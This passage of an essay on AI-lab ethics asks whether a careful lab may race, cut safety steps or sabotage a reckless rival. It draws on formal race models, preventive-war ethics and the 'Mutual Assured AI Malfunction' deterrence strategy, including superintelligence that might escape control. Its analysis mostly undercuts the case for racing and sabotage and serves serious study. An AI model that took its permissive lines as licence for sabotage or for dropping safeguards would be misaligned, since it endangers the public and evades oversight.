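A careful lab needs the prevent-disaster clause to justify racing only if its systems are dangerous enough that racing would break a rule. That same danger reduces the benefit it can claim from racing. The lab would also need the clause to justify dropping promised safety steps or sabotaging its rival, however safe its own systems are.

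### How much danger the breach removes

A reckless rival does not always threaten a catastrophe. A company might be reckless about the medical advice its chatbot gives, for instance. Preventing that harm could justify breaking a minor promise, but it would hardly justify wrecking the company's data centre.

Even when the threat is extinction, the lab should count only the difference its own breach makes. Someone in Samin's thread pointed out that the argument from 15% and 30% omits the probability that Anthropic finishes first and the probability that the other companies then don't build AGI as well.

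Suppose that racing raises the careful lab's chance of finishing first from 40% to 60%, and that nobody else builds AGI after the winner does. The total risk falls from 24% to 21%, so racing removes only 3 percentage points of risk, rather than the full 15-point gap between the two labs. That is still 240 million expected deaths, enough to count as a disaster under almost any rule. But the gain would disappear if the faster pace made each lab's system 3 points more dangerous. If the careful lab got ahead by cutting safety steps, and this raised its own risk to 25%, the total would be 27%, worse than if it had not raced at all.

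The case for racing is even weaker if winning doesn't stop the others. If both companies eventually build AGI and the two risks are independent, the chance that at least one system causes a catastrophe is 40.5%, whoever finishes first. The careful lab would do better to stay out, which leaves only the rival's 30% risk. A winner might use its system to stop the rival or to protect people from the rival's system, but the lab would have to show that this further plan is likely to work and doesn't break a more serious rule.

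The percentages are invented, and formal models of races are more careful. But the example is enough to show that a lab can be right about how dangerous its rival is and still be wrong to think that racing helps.

### What the lab could do instead

The clause applies only when the disaster can't be prevented without breaking a rule, and a careful lab can do several things about a reckless rival without breaking one.

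It can warn the public. One reply in Samin's thread was that if people at Anthropic believe the 15% and 30% figures, they should say so and ask the US government to stop everyone, including Anthropic, from building such a system.

The clause could be useful when a warning would break a rule. Suppose the careful lab discovers, during a joint project covered by a confidentiality agreement, that its rival is days away from releasing a model that gives usable instructions for making a pandemic virus. The rival ignores the lab's objections, and no regulator can act in time without public pressure. Announcing the danger, without the instructions, would break the agreement but probably stop the release. The clause plausibly requires the lab to speak out. It wouldn't permit the lab to race, because racing wouldn't stop a release that is days away.

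The careful lab can also share its safety methods, which could reduce the rival's risk directly. If the rival skips tests because they are slow and expensive, a quick and free test might lower its risk from 30% to 20%. On the earlier numbers, with the careful lab still winning 40% of the time, the total risk would fall from 24% to 18%, twice the reduction from racing. Sharing would help less if the rival doesn't care about safety, and some safety methods also make systems more useful, so sharing them could speed the rival up.

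A lab could also ask for regulation. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca, the AI researcher David Krueger said that the heads of AI companies are scared of what they are building and want something to defuse the race, but generally don't believe this is possible. Krueger thinks they are mistaken. If nobody could get huge numbers of computer chips and the energy to run them, the race could not continue at anything like its current pace. No single lab can bring that about, but a lab that hasn't asked for it has a weak case for claiming that racing was its only option.

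Finally, the lab can offer to slow down if its rival does. Saunders points out that negotiating takes few resources compared with racing, and that not trying guarantees failure. If the offer takes effect only when the rival accepts, the lab need not fall behind by making it. The hard part is checking that the rival complies. Saunders also suggests hiring away the rival's researchers and competing on safety and reliability. Saunders wonders whether the United States could have recruited every scientist able to build an atomic bomb during the Second World War and then not built one.

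The necessity test can't require a lab to try hopeless remedies. Someone who sees a child in a burning house doesn't have to call the owner before breaking a window. But AI races last for years, and a lab that has had that long to warn, share and negotiate can't claim it had no time.

A lab also can't dismiss a remedy just because it would lose its lead. Woollard discusses the philosopher Peter Unger's case of Bob, who has put nearly all his savings into a Bugatti that he can't insure. A runaway trolley is heading for a child, and Bob can save the child only by diverting the trolley into his car. Intuitively he must do it, although he will be poor for the rest of his life. Woollard explains this partly by saying that the car contributes to the problem, since Bob would have no objection to diverting the trolley if the car weren't there. A lab's lead plays a similar role when the lab would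 agree to a slowdown if it weren't ahead.

If these remedies really have failed, the lab should choose the least serious breach that would work, which may not be racing. Copying a rival's files, for example, is theft from one company, which is less serious than building a system with a 15% chance of killing everyone.

### When each lab suspects the other

A lab that passes the other tests must also be justified in believing that it does. Suppose lab A does a lot of research on the inner workings of its models but releases them to everyone at once. Lab B does less of this research but tries each model on a small group of users first. A notices that B neglects research that A considers essential, and B notices that A skips the trial period. Each knows why it made its own choices but sees only what the other leaves out, so each may conclude that it is careful and the other is reckless.

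Each lab's conclusion may be reasonable given its evidence. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people with different evidence can have different justified estimates of the same probability. But A and B can't both be right that the world would be safer if they won instead of the other, so if each races to keep the other from winning, at least one of them is not making the world safer.

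Among pairs of labs that race because each thinks the other reckless, therefore, at most half of the responses can help. In the first example in the earlier comparison of readings, labs had to be right more than 55% of the time. On those numbers, the permissive reading fails for racing whenever suspicion is mutual. The limit does not apply when only one lab suspects the other. It also does not apply to pre-emption, because both labs might be dangerous enough that stopping either would help.

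Self-interest makes it harder for a lab to notice that it is the one making the mistake. Saunders worries about money and power, and also that people who have spent years building something and making it safe find it hard to think critically about how it could go wrong. Saunders therefore wants people without a conflict of interest to take part in any high-risk decision. A reviewer with access to both A and B would have evidence that neither lab has. A lab that stands to gain from its rival's being reckless should need some outside confirmation before its belief that the rival is reckless counts as justified, though this will be hard to get if the rival refuses to let reviewers in.

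A lab can also be wrong about how close its rival is. Saunders warns against racing "your own shadow", meaning hurrying because the race seems close without checking whether it is. A competitor just behind the leader may have got there largely by copying, in which case it may be unable to overtake.

The atomic bomb project shows how a justified belief can go out of date. Albert Einstein warned President Roosevelt that such a bomb was possible, and fear that Hitler would get one first was a strong reason to build it. The physicist Joseph Rotblat resigned from the project when it became clear that Germany would not succeed. The project went on, and the United States used the bomb on Japan. Einstein later said he would have done nothing if he had known the Germans would fail. Saunders suggests that anyone who races should write down in advance what would make them stop and how they would stop.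 This seems the least a lab invoking the clause should do, because its permission lasts only as long as the threat.

### A self-fulfilling reason to race

In *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, Bradley and Saad (2025) examine the careful lab's reasoning through an imaginary company, OpenMind, which builds a computer emulation of a human brain. The emulation, Emma, is very probably conscious. To make her safe and useful, OpenMind deceives her, makes her suffer and deletes copies of her. The company could defend itself by arguing that if it took the time to treat Emma well, less ethical companies would capture the market and emulations would fare far worse.

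Bradley and Saad call this rationale "perversely self-fulfilling". If every company acts on it, they intensify the competition that each gives as its reason, whereas if they all disregard it, the competition eases and there is less reason to join in. Bradley and Saad don't think this is necessarily decisive, since they find the ethics of technological races difficult. But they advise scepticism towards anyone who claims to harm some for the greater good, because people have justified many historical atrocities this way.

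In the emulation example, the victim is the emulation, whereas a race to build dangerous AI threatens everyone. The point about competition applies to both, and it is especially strong for rule consequentialists, who evaluate a permission by what happens when people generally accept it. If labs generally accepted that a reckless rival justifies racing, some of the haste they observed in one another would result from that permission. Many rule consequentialists also hold that a moral code must be suitable for public knowledge. If the code were public, each lab would know that its rivals had the same permission, and could reasonably expect them to use it.

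The argument is weaker against a rival that would be reckless whatever anyone else did. A company run by people who reject the code has no reason to slow down just because others do.

So a lot depends on how other companies respond to restraint, and Samin's thread contains several guesses. Neel doubted that other labs would change much if Anthropic alone stopped trying to build AGI. Ben expected a large effect, because a company that shut down a multi-billion-dollar business for fear of causing extinction would alarm the public and its competitors' employees. Another commenter thought that AGI might come 5 to 10 years later if Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all stopped, since other developers mostly follow their lead. The commenter's example was o1, a model that OpenAI trained to reason at length before answering. Many people had been experimenting with the idea, but they invested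 heavily only after OpenAI showed that it worked.

If followers copy leaders in this way, a leader that speeds up also speeds up the companies behind it. That supports Bradley and Saad's view that the leader has a special burden to avoid contributing to a dangerous race. A lab chasing a reckless leader can more plausibly claim that it didn't create the danger, but it would still have to show that overtaking the leader would make people safer.

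## What models of AI races say about racing and cutting safety steps

A lab that races against a reckless rival is betting that its better chance of winning will outweigh any danger the haste adds. A short formula describes the bet. Let *w* be the probability that the careful lab finishes first, *c* the probability of disaster if it does, and *r* the probability of disaster if the rival does. If the race has only one winner, and only the winner's system can cause a disaster, then

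risk = *w* × *c* + (1 − *w*) × *r*

The table applies the formula to four cases. All the numbers are invented.

| What happens | *w* | *c* | *r* | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The careful lab carries on as before | 0.2 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 17% |
| It races and the rival doesn't react | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 14% |
| It races and the rival takes more risk | 0.4 | 0.05 | 0.25 | 17% |
| It races and cuts safety steps | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 15% |

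Racing lowers the risk of disaster by 3 percentage points if the rival doesn't react. If the disaster is human extinction, that reduction easily passes the size-of-harm test, the first of the four tests for invoking the prevent-disaster clause.

The third test, whether the breach is likely to work, is harder to pass. Even after racing, the careful lab loses 60% of the time, so each percentage point of risk the rival adds raises the total risk by 0.6 points. If the rival's risk rises from 20% to 25%, racing no longer reduces the total risk, and above 25% it increases it.

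If the lab also cuts safety steps, the risk is 15%, compared with 14% from racing alone. Racing alone is also the less serious breach, so cutting steps fails the second test, necessity. A lab that compared cutting steps only with carrying on as before would see a 2-point improvement and might mistakenly think the clause applied. Cutting steps would beat racing alone only if *c* stayed below 0.08, meaning that the lab's own system could become at most 3 points more dangerous in exchange for another 10 points of winning probability.

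If each lab thinks the other is reckless and both speed up, *w* may not change. Suppose it stays at 0.2 while the haste raises *c* to 0.07 and *r* to 0.23. The risk is then 19.8%, higher than if neither had raced.

### Why a rival takes more risk

The formula treats each lab's carelessness as fixed. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, instead let the teams choose how careful to be. Each team has a capability, a random number between 0 and some maximum *μ*, and picks a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds the first AI. If that team chose a safety level of 0.7, the chance of disaster is 30%.

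A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's safe success is as bad as a disaster.

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman then look for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team could do better by changing only its own. When no team knows any team's capability, including its own, each of *n* teams chooses a safety level of *μ*/(*en*), or complete safety if that exceeds 1. With *μ* = 1, two teams at full enmity choose 0.5, which gives a 50% chance of disaster. Five teams at full enmity choose 0.2, which raises the chance to 80%. Two teams with an enmity of 0.5 choose complete safety.

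Every team in this model skimps on safety because another team might win, not because it is reckless by temperament, though an observer who saw only one team would probably call it reckless. Enmity between teams is itself a source of danger in the model, which also creates a problem for anyone who wants to invoke the clause. The clause is for preventing disasters, and a rival's safe success isn't one, but a lab that has spent years thinking of its rival as the threat may find it hard to distinguish the two.

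The model also shows how a rival might react to a lab that catches up. When every team knows every other team's capability, the most capable team always wins, and its safety level equals its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams, *e*. If a reckless leader is 0.5 ahead and enmity is at its maximum of 1, the risk of disaster is 50%. If a careful lab then narrows the gap to 0.3, the leader lowers its safety level to 0.3 and the risk rises to 70%, while the careful lab still has no chance of winning.

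Armstrong and colleagues conclude that information can be dangerous. For two teams at full enmity with *μ* = 2, their formulas give no risk if neither team knows any capabilities, 33% if each knows only its own, and 42% if each knows both teams' capabilities.

### When the loser's system is dangerous too

In all these calculations, the race ends once somebody wins. Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, considers what happens if every competitor ends up with a working product. Each competitor decides how far to loosen the restrictions on its technology. Looser restrictions make the product stronger, which improves the competitor's chance of winning a prize. But loosening them past some unknown point triggers a catastrophe for everyone, so the probability of catastrophe depends only on the loosest restrictions any competitor chooses.

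A competitor stricter than the loosest one can therefore relax without adding danger, and doing so improves its chance of winning the prize. Polborn shows that in any equilibrium where players don't randomise, everyone chooses the same level. The possible equilibrium levels depend only on the most reckless player, the one who values winning most compared with avoiding catastrophe.

In Polborn's numerical example, even the most reckless player thinks a catastrophe is ten times as bad as winning is good. With two players, the chance of catastrophe even in the best equilibrium is 6.7% if a stronger product helps moderately in the contest, and 42% if a slight advantage is nearly decisive. With five players, the chances are 4.5% and 32%, because loosening safety slightly is less likely to beat four opponents than one. It is also always an equilibrium for every player to be completely reckless.

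Polborn's result shows why a careful lab would be tempted to cut safety steps when its rival does, but it doesn't support a lab that says it is doing so to prevent a disaster. If *c* is 5% and *r* is 20%, and both systems come into use, the risk in this model is 20% whether or not the careful lab loosens its restrictions to the rival's level. Loosening them improves the lab's chance at the prize, and keeping them doesn't put the public at greater risk. The prevent-disaster clause can't apply because breaking the rule wouldn't reduce the risk of disaster.

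*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026), a LessWrong post, separates the same two motives in a race with one winner. Two sides can each build superintelligence or pause, and either side's system would have the same probability of causing doom. If the other side pauses, a self-interested side prefers to pause too once that probability exceeds *W*/(*W* + *D*), where *W* is how good winning is and *D* is how bad doom is. If doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 10%. Above the threshold, the game is a stag hunt, in which each side wants to do what the other does, whether that is pausing or building.

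The second half of that preference has nothing to do with preventing disaster. If one side will build anyway, the probability of doom is the same whether or not the other joins in, and the second builder gains only an even chance of the prize. The author adds in the comments that if a loser's AI can also cause doom, pausing may be best whatever the other side does.

The careful lab isn't quite in this position, since it believes its own system is safer. If *c* is below *r* and only one lab can win, its victory would help prevent disaster. The assumption of a single winner is plausible if the first machine quickly outstrips everything else, as I.J. Good suggested, but not if several labs release similar systems within months of each other.

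### Copying a rival's unsafe steps

A lab might accept a more limited permission, staying careful until its rival skips a safety step and then skipping the same one. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) includes a strategy much like this in a simulated race. Two developers compete over many rounds for a large final prize, with smaller rewards along the way. An unsafe developer avoids the cost of precautions and moves *s* times as fast as a safe one, but with probability *p* it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Some players are always safe, some are always unsafe, and conditional players start out safe and then copy their opponent's previous move. Over time, players imitate those who do better.

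When the race is short and the final prize dominates the payoffs, the outcome depends on how many times faster unsafe work is (*s*) and the probability that an unsafe developer loses the prize to a disaster (*p*). Two unsafe developers share the prize sooner than two safe ones would, which makes it worth *s* times as much per round, but they keep it only with probability 1 − *p*. Both therefore do better if both are safe when *s*(1 − *p*) is less than 1, that is, when *p* is greater than 1 − 1/*s*. But an unsafe developer also beats a safe one to the prize, so safe behaviour spreads only if *p* is greater than 1 − 1/(3*s*). If unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast, the two thresholds are 33% and 78%. When *p* is between them, the developers would all be better off safe, but they tend to become unsafe.

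Adding the conditional players doesn't change these thresholds. The unsafe developer gets ahead in the first round and stays ahead, so a player that copies it afterwards takes on the same risk without catching up. Conditional players do much better in a long race, where the rewards along the way matter more than the final prize. In such a race, they outperform the always-safe players if unsafe conduct usually goes undetected, but do worse if it is likely to be detected. Retaliation therefore seems to be a substitute for enforcement, though it works poorly in a short race.

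Han and colleagues also find that below the lower threshold, developers all do better by being unsafe. A rule consequentialist can't rely on this result, because it counts only the developers' own payoffs. In the main version of the model, a setback hurts only the developer who took the risk. The results also hold when all the developers share the damage, but that version still leaves out harm to people outside the race. It may be reasonable for a company to accept a 30% chance of losing all its profits, but not a 30% chance of killing its neighbours.

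*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) extends a later version of the game to more than two companies. Every company can build up risk by choosing unsafe steps, but only the winner, or those tied for first, can suffer the setback. This is closer to the formula for *w*, *c* and *r*.

### What happens if the careful lab holds back

Racing is necessary only if restraint would leave the danger in place, and models differ on whether it would. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. According to the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety*, they find that if one firm can convincingly commit to moving more cautiously, its competitors should slow down too, which can leave all of them better off.

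They also find that more firms make the race riskier, whereas in Polborn's earlier model the risk is highest with two competitors. The results differ because the models rest on different assumptions. In the later model, splitting the same total resources among more firms shifts resources from safety towards speed. With enough firms, they keep racing even when each expects achieving AGI to leave it worse off. According to Dziuda, a catastrophe would hit them whether or not they took part, so they may as well take part and hope to win. This is a common defence of racing, and it again appeals to the prize for winning.

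Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, quantifies the value of restraint. In the paper's model, three equally careful labs are advancing from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making its AI more capable. Safety research continues throughout, so slower progress leaves more time to reduce the danger. A catastrophe at any lab ruins all three.

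If the labs race, each spends 50% of its computing power on capability research, and they finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that maximised their joint payoff, each would spend 0.06%, and they would finish in 69 months with a 6% chance of catastrophe. If only one lab adopted the lower share, the other two would cut theirs from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would be 57%. Restraint by one lab thus achieves only 27% of the reduction that the common rule does, but 18 percentage points is a lot of risk for one lab to remove, and it does so without breaking any promise or endangering anyone.

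In Gan's model, when labs are evenly matched or nearly so, rivals slow down if one lab slows down, provided the prize is large enough compared with what the labs keep whoever wins. With only two labs, any prize is large enough, so if one speeds up a little, the other does too. In the three-lab case that Gan works out, rivals don't react to small changes, and a lab that speeds up simply adds its own danger to theirs.

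Extra safeguards can have a similar side effect by prompting labs to race harder. When Gan raises the share of computing power that every lab devotes to safety from 5% to 25%, the labs put the other 75% into capability research. The chance of catastrophe falls to about 54%, but the same safeguards would bring it to 4% under a common rule. Racing may therefore still be harmful even when a lab keeps all its safety steps in place.

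Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, model two firms that can change speed at any time while safety research advances at a steady rate. If the leading firm gets ahead of the safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits. When the risk is low, the firms can't sustain a shared slow pace. When it is high, endless racing by both is not an equilibrium, but keeping level with safety research is. At intermediate risk, both are equilibria, so much depends on what the firms expect of each other.

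One of their examples falls in the middle range. Relative to current profits, two evenly matched firms earn 0.40 each if both pace and about 0.345 each if both race. A firm slightly in the lead would gain by slowing down if its rival then paced alongside it. If the rival would keep racing anyway, the leader earns 0.3396 by slowing down and 0.3448 by racing. The technology is the same in both cases, and only the rival's strategy differs.

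If labs generally accepted a strict reading of the prevent-disaster clause, and knew this about each other, each would have some reason to expect its rivals to match a slowdown. Fudenberg and Koh assume that firms care only about their own profits, but note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms also counted the losses to society. People who had internalised Hooker's code would count those losses.

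Secrecy makes pacing harder because a firm that can hide its internal models for a while can build up a lasting lead before its rival notices. Fudenberg and Koh therefore recommend openness about unreleased systems. This is compatible with Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman's warning against too much information, because teams in their model choose their safety level once, so knowing that a rival is close only gives them a reason to skimp on safety. Firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model can keep adjusting their speed, so they can also use the information to reward restraint.

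### A rival that never stops

The hardest case for restraint is a rival that will not slow down whatever anyone else does. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models this case. A firm can stop developing for good, but it doesn't know whether its rival is rational or a "crazy" type that never stops. If a rational rival stops, the firm learns this only after a delay.

In the model's illustrative example, each firm gets 10 if both stop immediately and about 1.2 if neither ever stops. A firm that stops while its rival never does gets about 0.7. When news of a stop takes two units of time to arrive on average, the formulas imply that both firms race until disaster if each thinks there is less than about a 9% chance that the other is rational. Between 9% and 17%, stopping immediately and racing until disaster are both equilibria. Above 17%, the probability that two rational firms never stop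 falls quickly as trust increases, so in this example fairly little trust is enough to make an endless race unlikely. Faster news doesn't always help, though, because it also gives a firm more reason to wait for proof that its rival has stopped before stopping itself.

A firm that knows its rival is crazy earns more by racing (1.2) than by not racing (0.7). But the disaster is certain either way, and the firm makes the extra money before it happens. On these assumptions, the prevent-disaster clause would give the careful lab no reason to race, even if its rival were certain to be reckless.

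*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models states rather than companies. A frontrunner and a laggard each either pause or race, and racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. The paper calculates how bad a catastrophe must be before each state would rather pause even if the other races. In one range of severity, the frontrunner pauses because it fears catastrophe and would probably win anyway, while the laggard races because it sees a small chance of overtaking. This case, called "Subversion", is the closest in the paper to a careful leader with a reckless pursuer. Two of the seven authors work at the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe, but the thresholds follow from assumptions that anyone can vary.

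In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), Amanda Askell, Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield discuss, without a formal model, how labs might build the necessary trust. They treat safe development as a collective action problem. They argue that companies are more likely to cooperate when they expect others to do so and when they lose less if others don't. This suggests steps a careful lab could take before concluding that racing is its only option, such as letting outsiders verify its restraint.

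### Numbers that nobody knows

All these results depend on assumed parameters. Han and colleagues built a model because data on the AI race are hard to get. Gan describes the numbers in the three-lab race as a scenario and takes the 75% from a judgment by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. With a starting figure of 25% instead, the common rule lowers the risk by only 21 points. Below about 12%, Gan can no longer make the labs choose the assumed speed in equilibrium, and surveys of AI researchers give medians of 5 to 10%.

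Few of the models contain a careful lab and a reckless one. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes two identical players who learn about safety at the same fixed rate. A companion work covers the case where one player invests more in safety than the other. Preliminary analysis of that case points to a "Saviour's Trap", in which winning carries a premium for the safer player. Polborn's players differ in how much they want to win, but all end up equally careless.

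A real lab doesn't know *w*, *c* or *r* either, and a modest error in any of them can change the verdict on racing. Suppose the careful lab believes its own risk is 5% when it is really 15%. Racing from *w* = 0.2 to *w* = 0.4 then lowers the total from 19% to 18%, and an increase of less than 2 points in the rival's risk would cancel the gain. If the lab's true risk is 25%, it is the more dangerous of the two, and racing raises the total from 21% to 22%.

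These errors bear on the fourth test, whether the lab's belief is justified. Anyone would find it hard to estimate *w*, which depends on the secret progress of two organisations, or *r*, which depends on what the rival does next. The lab has the best evidence about *c*, though self-interest may distort how it reads that evidence.

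## What the ethics of preventive war says about stopping a rival first

On the invented numbers used earlier, racing cuts the risk of disaster from 17% to 14% at best. Sabotage that permanently removed the rival from the race would cut it to 5%, the risk from the careful lab's own system. Pre-emption is therefore tempting, even though it breaks some of the code's most important rules. The closest developed argument about acting first concerns states that start wars to avoid worse ones.

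### Imminent attacks and distant ones

In the ethics of war, "pre-emption" has a specific meaning. *Preemption, Prevention and Predation* (Shue 2005) defines it as a response to an attack that is imminent or already on its way, which is narrower than sabotage or deception in general. A preventive war aims to disarm an adversary before it can attack. In 2002 the US government announced a policy of "preemptive" action even when the time and place of the enemy's attack were uncertain, which Shue argues was really a policy of preventive war.

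According to an article from the Carnegie Council, an American institute for ethics in international affairs, pre-emptive and preventive war do not differ morally in principle. Pre-emption is more legitimate because the evidence for it is usually better. Enemy preparations rarely prove that war is coming, but they are a firmer basis for action than a gamble on the more distant future.

By this standard, stopping a reckless AI project would usually count as prevention. A rival that has bought chips and dismissed its safety team may be years from building anything catastrophic, and it may run out of money or change its mind first. The earlier case of the pandemic-virus model is closer to an imminent attack, because the careful lab knows what the model does and that its release is days away.

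Even that comparison is imperfect, because the reckless developer isn't planning to attack anyone. Observers can often infer an army's purpose from where it gathers, but no one intends an accident, and the developer may not know which of its systems will be the dangerous one.

### If every state may strike first

In *Preventive War* (2004), the philosopher David Luban rejects a general permission to strike first, because states that accepted it would fight too many wars. He takes this objection from the just war theorist Michael Walzer and recasts it in rule-consequentialist terms. Luban accepts that the two claims behind such a permission are sometimes true: a state's security is worth defending, and fighting now may be better than fighting later on worse terms.

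Luban judges a norm by whether it would work if states mostly followed it. If he assumed that they always did, the best norm would probably be pacifism, which would contain nothing about how to deal with aggressors. Hooker and Fletcher assume less than full acceptance of rules for much the same reason.

The permission that fails this test lets a state start a war whenever that is more advantageous than waiting until an attack is imminent. Even Henry Kissinger warned before the 2003 Iraq war against making prevention a universal principle, since it would entitle India and Pakistan to attack each other. Luban adds that during the Cold War either superpower could have claimed the same right as soon as it saw a military opportunity.

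Some of Luban's objections apply even to leaders who act in good faith. They have no accurate way to estimate how likely a future attack is, and people seldom reason well when the stakes are high. Even the leaders of the threatening state may not know what they will intend in a few years. Once a preventive war has begun, nobody can find out whether the attack would have come. Similarly, a lab that sabotaged a rival's project would never see what the finished system would have done, so it could conclude that it had prevented a disaster even when the alarm was false.

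Permission to strike first also creates new threats. Shue, building on the work of the strategist Thomas Schelling, describes how a rule against striking first makes it safer for each state to wait, which makes waiting safer for its rival. With permission to strike first, waiting becomes more dangerous for each state, and therefore for its rival.

In an invented example of how this happens, a state suffers 10 units of harm if it is attacked first and 4 if it attacks first, since even a successful war does harm. Waiting is then better as long as the chance of being attacked is below 40%. Under a well-established rule against first strikes, that chance might be 5%, so waiting leads to 0.5 units of harm on average. If a general permission to strike first raises the chance to 50%, the average rises to 5 and attacking becomes the better choice. The rival can make the same calculation, which raises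 the chance of an attack further.

Labs that could sabotage each other on suspicion would face a similar problem and would have good reason to hide their work. Because a reckless lab also hides its work, this secrecy would look like grounds for more suspicion.

Shue allows an exception for what he calls predatory terrorists, who are determined to kill no matter what others do. Attacking them can't start a vicious circle, because their conduct doesn't depend on ours. A developer that would be reckless regardless of how its competitors behaved is similar in this respect. But Shue warns that such attacks can still backfire. During the Vietnam War, the number of Vietcong fighting rose even as the Pentagon kept counting their dead. And if the attacks hit people who were not predatory, others like them gain a reason to strike first. Likewise, researchers from a sabotaged lab could take their methods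 to another company, and similar labs would prepare to be attacked next.

### Luban's exception for rogue states

Luban defends a limited permission for preventive war, using the case of Hitler. If Britain and France had attacked Germany in about 1935 or 1936, when it was rearming but still weak, they might have prevented the Second World War. Luban would allow preventive war against a state with a militaristic outlook, an ideology that approves of violence, a record of acting on it and a growing capacity to threaten others. An attack by such a state can be so likely that it is effectively imminent, even if years away.

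Only the potential victim may use this permission. Luban thinks the weapons that Saddam Hussein's Iraq was expected to acquire threatened Iran or perhaps Israel, so the permission could have covered a war by either country but not one by the United States.

Luban also rejects calculating imminence by accumulating the chance of an attack over many years. If the chance is 10% each year, the chance of at least one attack in *N* years is 1 − 0.9^*N*, which passes 80% after a little over 15 years. By that method, nearly any long-standing rival would count as an imminent threat. Luban argues that a 10% annual chance suggests the rival does not currently intend to attack, and that the high cumulative chance mostly reflects changes that might happen later. The case for war should rest on the rival's history, policy and probable intentions.

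This reply is less convincing for AI accidents, which require no change of intention. If a careless developer ran a 10% chance of catastrophe every year, the 80% would be a fair measure of the danger. But that danger would be spread over 15 years, which is a long time to persuade a government to act.

A more serious obstacle for the careful lab is Luban's requirement that the threat "arise from the intentions of the target state". He excludes negligence to keep the number of permissible wars small. Otherwise, a country could become a legitimate target by emitting large amounts of greenhouse gas. He acknowledges that this limit may look arbitrary, since a neighbouring country's toxic waste can kill people just as terrorists can. Kahn's definition of disaster similarly depends on what would happen if everyone had the permission.

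A reckless AI developer is much more like the polluter than like Hitler, so Luban's exception doesn't cover it unless the developer also means to use its system against others. Restricting the permission to potential victims was meant to leave only one or two states with a right to act, but everybody is a potential victim of a global catastrophe, so every state and every company would have that right.

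The exception is hard to apply even to intentional threats. Preventing the war would have been easiest in the mid-1930s, yet in 1937 Winston Churchill still thought Hitler might turn out to be one of the great figures whose lives enrich history.

Luban argues that a broad permission for preventive war would produce more violence, while defenders of such a permission say that early wars avoid larger ones. Luban admits that nobody can test this by experiment. He relies on history, especially that of twentieth-century Europe, where states that treated war as ordinary policy killed tens of millions of people. That history is good evidence about invasions but weaker evidence about covert damage to a company's computers, which might kill nobody.

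### Supreme emergencies

Walzer thinks a state may deliberately violate the rules of war only in what he calls a supreme emergency. His main example is the threat of a Nazi conquest of Europe. That threat might have justified Britain in bombing German cities and killing civilians, though he thinks most of the bombing came long after it could have been necessary. He also holds that the rule against killing civilians still applies in such an emergency, so leaders who break it do wrong even when they have to break it.

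Jenkins's University of Colorado dissertation, *On Good People* (2014), gives a rule-consequentialist account of the same cases. On this account, an act in war is wrong if it breaks the code that would best minimise the horror of war once soldiers and policymakers had internalised it. By horror, Jenkins means suffering and death that are especially gruesome or tragic. The code's rules are nearly absolute, but it includes Hooker's prevent-disaster clause, which Jenkins applies to supreme emergencies. This removes Walzer's paradox, because a person who follows the clause does nothing wrong.

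Jenkins takes three conditions from Walzer and another just war theorist, Brian Orend. The threatened outcome must be far worse morally than the response, the threat must be real and close to succeeding, and there must be no other way to stop it. Orend wants public proof that the victim's armed forces are about to collapse. He also suspects that leaders declare supreme emergencies too readily because they lack the imagination to find alternatives.

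Walzer requires that the emergency threaten the survival of a political community. Jenkins objects that this would treat the massacre of 200,000 civilians differently depending on whether they made up a whole community. The disagreement matters little for human extinction, which would end every community. The careful lab would struggle to show that the disaster is close and to prove it. A forecast that a rival's third model from now could be catastrophic falls far short of the public proof Orend requires.

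Another dispute is about who may act. Walzer reserves the decision for political leaders. Jenkins would extend it to a soldier who has lost contact with superiors and can stop a nuclear explosion in a city only by torturing or killing innocent people, provided the soldier has excellent evidence.

### Enemies who break the rules

When an enemy breaks the rules of war, soldiers can suffer for obeying them long before anything like a supreme emergency. Jenkins finds Walzer too strict because he thinks a soldier facing torture or enslavement should not have to wait until a whole nation is about to fall before breaking any rule.

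Jenkins finds Hooker too permissive. On Jenkins's reading, Hooker lets people stop following rules towards those who ignore them whenever compliance would require a significant personal sacrifice. Soldiers constantly face such sacrifices, so they could abandon the rules as soon as the other side broke them. This objection is probably unfair to Hooker, since he and Fletcher hold that the rule against killing innocent people binds whatever others do. But it is a good objection to anyone who would turn Hooker's limited exception into a general licence to retaliate.

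Jenkins prefers the view that soldiers may break the rules only after bearing a substantial burden, and only if something terrible, beyond the normal horrors of war, is almost certain otherwise. A soldier may not take a human shield even if there is no other way to survive. By the same standard, a lab that loses customers because its rival skips safety tests has suffered a normal hardship of competition. It wouldn't be entitled to sabotage the rival in retaliation, even if it faced bankruptcy.

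### Deterring a rival's bid for AI dominance

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang apply similar reasoning to states developing superintelligence, AI that far exceeds people at nearly every mental task. They argue that a state close to superintelligence threatens its rivals because it might use the system to dominate them or might lose control of it. Rivals would therefore threaten to sabotage the project. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War.

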